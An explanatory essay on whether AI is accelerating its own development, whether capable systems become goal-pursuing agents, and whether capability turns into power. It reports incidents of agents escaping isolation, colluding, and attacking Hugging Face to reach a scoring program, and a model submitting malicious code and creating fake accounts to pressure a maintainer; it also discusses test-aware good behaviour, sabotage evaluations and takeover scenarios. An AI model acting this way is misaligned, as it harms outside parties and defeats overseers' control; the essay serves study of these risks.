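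*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to use such measurements. Cunningham works at METR, which supported the project. The nine economists ask what would happen if the supply of human researchers and computing power stayed fixed.

In the economists' basic model, better algorithms have two effects. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which speeds up the search. The economists measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates on its own if the two elasticities add up to more than 1.

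For example, if *r* is 1.2, the first effect has an elasticity of 0.17. If AI's research effort grows in proportion to software quality, the second effect has an elasticity of 1, and the total is 1.17. If chips are fixed and Greenblatt's formula is right, the second elasticity falls to 0.55 and the total to 0.72, so progress fades.

Using real data, the economists then calculated that the loop would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimated that the real figure had been about 9% since coding agents appeared. To sustain the loop, a model ten points better would have to make research about four times as productive, but at 9% a point it would make research only 2.4 times as productive.

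By this estimate, the loop doesn't yet sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough, and they found ample evidence that the benefit per point has been rising. They also list inputs that could run short, including data, computing power for experiments and people with good judgment about research. In the July note, the two METR researchers did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

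The paper also separates narrow abilities from broad ones. AI might become much better at optimizing training programs, and so speed up its own development, without improving nearly as much at medicine or management. Accelerationists would then get fewer of the benefits they expect from this speedup. Catastrophists would have less reason to fear an AI that outplans people in every field, though they might still fear one that excelled at programming and hacking.

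### How much AI helps researchers

Companies have published much evidence that AI helps their researchers. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It added that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated what the figure might mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, then under a standard economic model, eight times as much code makes each researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Greenblatt's formula converts that to 1.8 times the progress if computing power stays the same. For progress to double, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive.

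Kwa's estimate hardly depends on how well code can substitute for other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions. If code substitutes badly, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so they can have produced eight times as much code only if AI made each hour of coding far more productive. That leaves them a lot of time for other work. If code substitutes well, researchers will have moved time toward coding, so AI must have helped less with each hour.

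Kwa's estimate depends much more on whether the new code is as good as the old. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task. If Anthropic's code is padded to a similar degree, the estimate falls to about 2. Engineers may also be writing programs they would never have bothered with before, such as a web page for watching an experiment run. Kwa's central guess is about 2.5, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

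Asking people how much AI helps them is less reliable. In the same trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was between 1.4-fold and twofold. The gap is plausible because people use AI most for tasks it does quickly, which may not be the most valuable ones. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey was little use as evidence, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

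OpenAI reported that in mid-August its research organization used 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for every workday of human labor (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The median researcher spent more than $600 a day on running agents, and those at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. Researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. People still set the priorities, and researchers rarely delegated high-level planning to agents.

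These figures support the claim that AI helps researchers, but they are weaker evidence of faster progress, because a company that runs twice as many experiments may learn half as much from each one. OpenAI wrote in September that the overall pace of progress would probably not keep up with such measures. In November it published a second set, which classed changed lines of code and research experiments as outputs, along with the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Only the index bears directly on whether models are improving faster, since the code and experiments that researchers produce are inputs to building better models.

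### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI speeds up AI progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR placed a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 12. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

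METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models the company has not released. It estimated that since October 2025 scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

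Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and otherwise no change of pace. Evidence from unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration more likely. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the result surprised at least one well-informed forecaster.

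METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so without AI, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier pace.

Both numbers warrant caution. The index covers well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. "Twice as fast" also holds only if every point on the index represents an equal gain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

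Readers also cannot check most of the argument. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is believable, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to a competitor. But the removal leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgment, and METR's staff disagreed somewhat about how to interpret what they saw.

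In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The investigation revealed that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

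METR's estimates therefore support the claim that AI speeds up progress, at least on tasks that are easy to grade. They don't show that the speed-up sustains itself, because Anthropic was also adding resources. Its spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

Two of METR's other findings bear more closely on whether the loop could sustain itself. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks holding back Anthropic's progress. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that it might soon. The finding about bottlenecks is especially hard to check because Anthropic redacted the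 analysis behind it.

### How much credit belongs to AI

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR ruled out growth in the computing power used to train models as an explanation, but companies also use computing power to run research experiments, and the amount used for experiments may have grown much faster than before.

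His argument uses Greenblatt's formula. If AI doubles what researchers can do, they have twice as many ideas to test, so the company has a good reason to double the chips for experiments too. The extra labor multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and the extra chips multiply it by 2^0.45, or 1.37, so together they double it. Labor therefore accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Research compute accounts for 36%, and other causes account for the remaining 20%.

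Comments from Anthropic's staff to METR give this picture some support. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, repeats one researcher's remark that they were "no longer bottlenecked on code" but were still short of ideas and compute.

The calculation depends on what extra chips cost. Tadepalli assumes that a company can double its research compute at a constant price per chip, though he concedes that the price probably rises, because the company must take chips from training and paying customers. If it does rise, the company will add fewer chips, and AI's share of the credit will be larger. He estimates that this share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling.

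METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic's researchers had lost access to AI a year ago, they would have had fewer ideas to test, and the company would have bought fewer chips to test them. Counting both losses as effects of removing AI fits METR's higher figure. If the researchers had kept AI but the supply of research chips had stayed fixed, progress would have sped up much less, which fits Tadepalli's lower figure.

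His version is the right one for deciding whether the loop sustains itself, since that claim is about what happens when outside inputs stay fixed. If he is right, AI alone raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.4 times its earlier level. The company could still keep accelerating as long as it could buy more chips, partly with revenue from its models. Cunningham and colleagues include this wider loop in their model. It requires power plants and chip factories, so it would probably be slower than a software-only loop, and governments could see it more easily.

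### Google's two accounts

Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of its progress. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that the company had found no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

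Both accounts of whether AI makes progress faster could be true. Kavukcuoglu may have meant that AI helps the company release models more often, which the company could do without improving them any faster over a year. AI may also have only recently begun to speed up progress. Even without a speed-up, AI could be contributing, because if discoveries are getting harder, progress might have slowed without its help.

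Google and Anthropic both use AI to write a great deal of code, but only Anthropic has measured a clear acceleration in its progress. Google's experience therefore weakens the case for inferring faster progress from the amount of code AI writes. Anthropic may use its agents better, or its index may exaggerate the change. An outside evaluator could test these explanations by applying the same method to both companies.

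### Measuring the loop directly

According to METR's July note, the most uncertain link is how much faster a more capable model lets researchers find better algorithms. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that people should test such questions instead of only debating them.

A company could estimate how much its newest model adds to research by giving two similar groups of researchers the same computing budget for three months, one with that model and the other with last year's. If the first group found improvements that cut training costs by 30% and the second found 15%, the difference would be an estimate of the newer model's contribution. Repeating the test with each generation would show whether that contribution was growing fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. Three months may be too short to show the value of the best ideas, and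 a company in a race will not want to restrict half its researchers to an older model. But even a small trial would help separate the effect of better models from the effects of more chips and staff, which have so far all increased together.

Better records would help even without experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research is done by AI and how they divide their computing power. Cunningham and colleagues also want to know how fast each company's algorithms are becoming more efficient. With all three figures, outsiders could estimate how much of any speed-up would remain if a company stopped buying chips.

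## Do general agents emerge from capable systems?

Both camps expect an AI that is good enough at hard problems to act as an agent, choosing actions over many steps to bring about an outcome and adjusting when obstacles arise. Developers already sell systems that fit this description. But people use the word "agency" for at least four things, and a system could have some of them without the others. A company's bookkeeper could show all four:

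| Kind of agency | What it means | The bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated work | Carrying out a long task on instruction | Prepares the year's accounts when asked |
| Steady pursuit | Working toward one goal across different situations | Keeps at it through an office move and a change of software |
| Unrequested goals | Having aims that nobody asked for | Cares about passing the audit, not about accurate accounts |
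| Instrumental seeking | Acquiring resources, or avoiding removal, as a means to something else | Gets hold of the director's password because it may be useful |

The automated economy that accelerationists want only needs AI to do the work people assign it. If AI can manage a factory's purchasing or test a new drug when someone tells it to, prices fall and medicine improves. If the AI had goals of its own, they would only interfere with that work.

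A takeover by AI needs the other three. The AI has to keep a goal long enough to carry out a plan, the goal has to differ from what its developers intended, and the AI has to gather power or resist shutdown because doing so serves the goal. A takeover by people who command obedient AI, which the AI Futures Project also fears, would not require the AI to have unrequested goals.

Success at delegated work is therefore evidence for the catastrophists' picture only if that kind of agency tends to bring the others with it.

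### The money pump

One argument that general agents do emerge from capable systems comes from decision theory. It concludes that any sufficiently capable mind will act as if it were maximizing expected utility. Such a mind gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and judges an action by multiplying each possible outcome's utility by its probability and adding up the results. A 50% chance of an outcome worth 10, with nothing otherwise, has an expected utility of 5, so the mind would choose it over a guaranteed outcome worth 4. If an AI chose this way and cared about the state of the world, nearly any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and stay switched on.

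Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes the case for expecting minds to take this form. An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes things it values, and the standard illustration is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers a red bicycle to a blue one, a blue one to a green one, and a green one to a red one. It will pay $1 to swap any bicycle for one it prefers, and it starts with the green bicycle and $30:

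1. It pays $1 to swap green for blue.
2. It pays $1 to swap blue for red.
3. It pays $1 to swap red for green.

The agent now has the bicycle it started with and $27. After ten rounds it has no money left. An agent that preferred red to blue and blue to green, but not green to red, would have stopped at red after paying $2.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the expected-utility formula if and only if they meet four conditions:

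- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that might yield X to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

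The argument for AI is that an agent that breaks one of these conditions can lose something and get nothing in return, and that a sufficiently advanced AI will avoid such losses, so it will meet all four conditions and act like a maximizer.

### Why the theorem does not settle the matter

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in *There are no coherence theorems* that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result only describes agents that already meet the four conditions, and has nothing to do with waste or exploitation. The claim that other agents lose out depends on money-pump arguments, and Thornley thinks the one for completeness fails.

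Suppose an agent that plans deliveries can save a customer either $100 or two days, and it prefers neither. If it were indifferent, raising the $100 to $101 would make it prefer saving the money. If it still prefers neither, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

A trader could try to exploit the gap by offering the agent two days in place of the $100, and then $90 in place of the two days. The agent has no preference in either trade, so it might accept both and end up with $90 when it could have had $100. It can avoid this by following a rule never to accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the $100, it would refuse the $90. The rule doesn't make the agent act against its preferences, because it never preferred $90 to two days. Thornley shows that the rule works against every money pump for completeness, provided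 that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead.

*Money-Pump Arguments*, a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, gives money-pump arguments for all four conditions, but the arguments for the other three assume completeness. If Thornley is right, they don't show that an agent with preferential gaps has to meet those three conditions either. Thornley has since proposed training agents to have a preferential gap between running for a shorter time and running for a longer one, so that they would have no reason to give anything up to delay their own shutdown.

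The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised a more general objection in 2018. Any behavior maximizes some utility function if the function can depend on the whole history of events. The bicycle trader, for example, is consistent if it values trading itself. The theorem therefore implies that an AI will seek resources only if we also assume that the AI cares about the future state of the world, and much of the dispute between the two sides is about that assumption.

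A weaker version of the argument still holds. Training rewards results, so it tends to remove habits that waste effort on the training tasks. This is a reason to expect an AI to pursue goals steadily on similar tasks. It doesn't give much reason to expect a single goal to govern everything the AI does, because training does little to remove inconsistencies that never worsen its results.

### Services or agents

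K. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* described an alternative to general agents in which a large collection of AI services each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. To design a hospital, one service might draw up plans, another might check them for fire safety and a third might estimate the cost, while people chose among the results. Together the services could do anything people can do, including developing new services, but none of them would need a goal beyond its current task. Drexler accepted that someone could build a general agent, but argued that people could have the benefits of superintelligence without one.

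The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that such restraint would not last. Agents are more useful than tools because they don't have to wait for people. Suppose a task takes 50 steps of 30 seconds each, and a person needs ten minutes to check each step. The system would finish in 25 minutes alone but need almost nine hours with the checks, so a company that skipped them could undercut one that kept them. Gwern also expected agents to become more capable than tools, because a system that chooses what to look up, which experiments to run and how long to think can learn more than one that takes whatever data it is given.

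Companies have mostly done what Gwern predicted. They sell agents that choose their own steps, and OpenAI's researchers rely on them heavily. Drexler was also partly right, since most of these agents receive a bounded task and a budget, and stop when they finish the task or use up the budget.

Gwern's argument from competition explains only why companies build agents for delegated work. Competition gives companies no reason to want agents with unrequested goals, which make a product worse. Predicting a takeover requires the further assumption that training AI to complete long tasks also gives it goals its developers did not intend.

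### Models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans reject the premise that large models are intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that many others have gathered. A market price summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know without being an agent, and they see a language model as a similar summary of a vast collection of human writing. They would rather study how such models change society, as historians have done with print.

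This description fits pretraining, when a model only predicts text. It fits less well after developers have trained the model to finish tasks and connected it to tools. For example, a coding agent whose program crashes usually tries another approach.

A system can also be both a social technology and an agent of some kind. The four scholars list bureaucracies as social technologies, yet bureaucracies pursue goals, defend their budgets and sometimes outlive their purpose. The comparison may be most useful for explaining where unrequested goals could come from, because models learn from writing full of people who want to win, help their friends and stay alive.

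### Whether models have consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models' preferences fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which event each would prefer, then repeated the questions with the order within each pair reversed.

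From the answers they estimated an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², for each outcome. The chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. Their preferences also formed fewer loops like the bicycle trader's. The largest models had loops in under 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

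The results that bear on instrumental seeking are mixed. Larger models were more opposed to having their preferences changed, but also more averse to gaining power by coercion. Their liking for other kinds of power was moderate and didn't change with size.

The models had to answer "A" or "B", so they could not reply that they had no preference. This matters for Thornley's objection because consistent answers in this format don't rule out preferential gaps. To detect a gap, the researchers would have had to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changed. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell also found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the values models appear to hold are unstable across different ways of presenting the questions. This is a reason to be careful with Mazeika and colleagues' most striking result, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for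 one Japanese life.

The larger problem is that the experiments mostly recorded models' answers rather than their actions. A film critic can rank 500 films consistently without ever trying to get one made. Consistent preferences would help an AI pursue a goal steadily, but they are not evidence that it pursues one. Mazeika and colleagues note that their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values. They also found that larger models' preferences resembled one another, probably because developers train them on overlapping text. One would expect this similarity from a cultural technology.

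### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, looked at behavior instead. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

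In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 centimeters, and a model that measures well enough to reach 17 builds one of 16. It scores 0.5. A model that measures badly and could reach only 16 would score 1 for the same tower, because it used its full ability. To find out what each model could do, the researchers tested its skills separately and simulated an agent that used them fully.

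Most of the eight models tested in the spring of 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. They often took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. They could easily have been more accurate, since averaging 16 measurements would have cut the error from 10% to 2.5%. Prompts urging the models to try harder helped only somewhat. The best performers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close to the maximum.

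These models are now old, and the researchers could not properly test reasoning models, which often invented the results of their own actions. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the agents of late 2026. But the study found that a model's ability is separate from its tendency to use that ability, which counts against the idea that goal-directedness comes automatically with capability.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent's behavior held up when the researchers altered the environment without making the task harder, and when the agent had to reach intermediate goals first. Harder tasks did affect its behavior, as did irrelevant cues that looked like goals.

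### The "hot mess" study

A system that pursued the wrong goal steadily would fail in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, therefore split models' errors into a consistent part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. A bathroom scale that always reads 2 kilograms too high has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0%. One that reads 2 kilograms too high or too low equally often has no bias and a variance of 4, so its incoherence is 100%. Both have the same total error, but only the first kind of error could come from a system pursuing a goal, because it is always in the same direction.

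The researchers gave models the same questions and coding tasks at least 30 times each. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. When the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their errors was random.

Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. The researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were considerably more random. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and, though the evidence was less clear, more random on the hardest ones.

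Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, catastrophists have less reason to fear an AI that works steadily toward such a goal. The conclusion is bad news for accelerationists, because an agent that fails unpredictably on long tasks is a poor worker.

The conclusion goes further than the evidence. First, incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model becomes more dependable. If squared bias falls from 5 to 1 and variance from 5 to 3, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, even though both kinds of error have shrunk. Second, the tasks had clear correct answers, and the researchers believe the training objectives matched them well. They expect bias to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing, which is the situation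 catastrophists worry about.

Random errors also shrink if something corrects them. Averaging several answers to the same question divides their variance by the number of answers. An agent acting in the world usually can't average its attempts, because it can't undo its actions and try again, but a group of agents can check one another's work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills on practice targets. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined roughly 1,300 records of what agents did and the reasoning they wrote as they worked.

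The investigators used AI to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack. An agent could have several:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored them, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the scoring program in about 60% of cases, and solutions or other agents' records in about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and an agent's written reasoning may not be the real cause of its actions.

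The incident is strong evidence that the agents pursued a goal steadily. They worked toward passing the test for days, changed their approach when it failed, and gave their notes to other agents before their own runs ended. They also corrected some of one another's mistakes. Their judgment was much worse than their persistence. They were trying to fool a check that OpenAI had never put in place, and a simple form of cheating they had discovered within hours would have earned full marks.

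The incident is also evidence of unrequested goals, though modest ones. OpenAI had asked the agents to solve their tasks in a particular way, but they tried to get a passing score by any means that worked. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, and one group dropped a plan to email a real person after another agent objected. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

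The evidence on instrumental seeking is mixed. Agents collected login details and wider access because these might be useful later, as the theory predicts. But they did not protect their own survival. Some agreed to experiments that would probably end their runs and make them fail their tasks, because the results would help the other agents. An AI takeover would not necessarily require each agent to preserve itself, just as an army can win even if some of its soldiers sacrifice themselves.

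Each agent had a bounded task and a limited budget, like the services Drexler describes, but when the agents could communicate, they formed a larger project that nobody had designed. This is a problem for Drexler's view, because limiting each service is not enough to prevent such projects if the services can combine.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their behavior arose in training.

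### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident the same month. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt caused no harm.

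Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. The conditions were unusually permissive. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave models open internet access and turned off some safety filters to find out what the models could do. Internet access is no longer standard in its hacking tests.

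The model was still trying to complete its assigned task, so the incident is weaker evidence of unrequested goals than the attack on Hugging Face. It is better evidence of steady pursuit and instrumental seeking, because the model sought access to other people's systems to complete that task. Catastrophists have long warned that an AI could do harm in this way while pursuing a harmless goal.

The model may have misunderstood its situation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were not real. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. This is further reason not to infer how a model will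 act from its stated preferences.

How common such behavior seems depends greatly on what one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems, after a configuration error had connected supposedly offline tests to the internet. A search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. That is one case in 120 million records, compared with about one run in five in the British test. But in most of those records the model had no opportunity to do anything similar. The low rate is therefore reassuring about ordinary use, but the British test is a better guide to what happens when a capable agent has a hard task, internet access and few safeguards.

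None of this shows a model secretly working toward a long-term goal of its own. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, came closer to testing for that by checking whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed case of sabotage, though the models tested were older than Mythos 5.

### Where the agency came from

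Developers deliberately built AI to do delegated work. Hägele and colleagues point out that a language model doesn't optimize for any outcome until reinforcement learning trains it to. Developers then add tools and a budget that lets the agent work for days. Persistence has a similar origin, because a model that gives up easily gets less reward in training and sells badly. OpenAI's name for the main model in the Hugging Face attack described it as highly persistent.

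Nobody asked for agents that would break into another company to learn how a test was scored, but this behavior does not seem to have come from capability alone. In a separate analysis of its hacking tests, UK AISI found that every model sometimes tried to cheat, but that more capable models did not cheat more. It concluded that the details of training matter a lot. Reinforcement learning is a plausible source of the behavior, since it can reward a model for passing a check by any means. OpenAI has said that its agents had used unauthorized message boards during training since May.

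"Emerge" is therefore a misleading word for what has happened so far. Developers train models to be persistent, and the models seem to learn to pursue scores as a side effect. Catastrophists can accept this, because their argument requires only that developers fail to control which goals a model acquires. The evidence is a bigger problem for Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals. Models may not want things the way people do, but agents that coordinate a break-in for days behave enough like something with a goal to cause the same damage.

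If training causes the problem, better training might remove it. When UK AISI replayed its scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often. But they also remarked more often that they were in a test, so they may have learned to behave well only when they recognize a test.

A developer could investigate why models cheat by training two copies of the same model to equal ability. One would practice on tasks with a flawed scoring program that rewards cheating, and the other on tasks after people had fixed the scoring and removed any that were impossible. The developer would then give both copies unfamiliar, impossible tasks in a secure environment. If only the first copy cheated, the developer could attribute the cheating to the flawed scoring. If both did, the tendency would probably come from training for persistence in general, which developers would find much harder to give up because customers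 are paying for it.

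## Does capability turn quickly into power?

Even an extremely capable AI would change little if it stayed in the laboratory. Both camps therefore assume that whoever has the most capable AI, or the AI itself, can soon reshape the economy or dominate rivals. Reshaping the economy requires millions of firms and households to buy AI, learn to use it and reorganize their work, but dominating rivals might require only one company or army to do so.

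Accelerationists mostly need the economic change, because new medicines help only once they reach patients. Catastrophists mostly need dominance. Some also fear a slower route that Amadori and colleagues describe, in which organizations hand over so many decisions to AI that nobody dares to switch it off. Like the economic change, that route depends on wide adoption.

### From a lead in AI to a decisive strategic advantage

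The argument that the first builder of superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and so could dominate everyone else, runs roughly as follows:

1. A company or state builds AI that can do most AI research.
2. Its research accelerates, and a small lead grows until rivals cannot catch up.
3. Its AI designs new weapons, such as cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, defenses against nuclear missiles and coordinated swarms of drones.
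4. It builds and deploys these weapons in large numbers, with help from automated factories.
5. It disables its rivals' defenses, or threatens to, and forces them to end their own AI programs.

A small lead can grow because the same delay matters more when progress is faster. Suppose a rival is always six months behind. If AI software becomes twice as good every six months, the leader's software is twice as good as the rival's. If it becomes twice as good every month, the leader's is 64 times as good. This assumes AI research keeps accelerating instead of running short of chips or ideas.

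To turn its capability into military power, a leader in AI would still have to build and deploy weapons. A missile defense design protects nobody until factories have made the interceptors and crews have tested them, and meanwhile rivals may notice and respond. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not dominate the Soviet Union, partly because it had few bombs in the early years.

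Automated factories would shorten this step, but robots are still expensive. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. This is good evidence against a rapid industrial explosion on current trends, but weaker evidence about a world with superintelligence, which might design much cheaper robots. A government that feared defeat might also buy robots regardless of cost.

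Cyberattacks need no factories, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face used only software. But disabling a nuclear arsenal is far harder than breaking into a company, and the attacker could not rehearse on the real target. If even a few missiles survived, the attacker could lose several cities. Gaining a decisive advantage through software alone would therefore require near-perfect reliability, which current agents lack.

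Seizing power at home might require less. Amadori and colleagues describe "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence, perhaps through a backdoor an engineer hid in it, overthrows the government. The weapons would come from an army that already relied on AI, so this danger also depends on military adoption, but not on building a new arsenal.

### The stages between a model and its effects

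Normalists object to treating capability as power. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new technology to its social effects into four stages, each with its own measurements and obstacles:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A large language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Product | A code editor that uses the model | Experiments on how much it helps people | Making it reliable enough to use |
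| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps | Surveys | Learning to use it, concerns about safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person becomes normal | Economic statistics | Reorganizing firms, changing laws and customs |

Their historical example is the electrification of factories. Early owners often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else, which gained them little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work. Better motors would not have brought those gains much sooner.

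Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. In a passage that AI Futures Project quotes and disputes, Narayanan and Kapoor review about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior or outcomes, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A newer tool for detecting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

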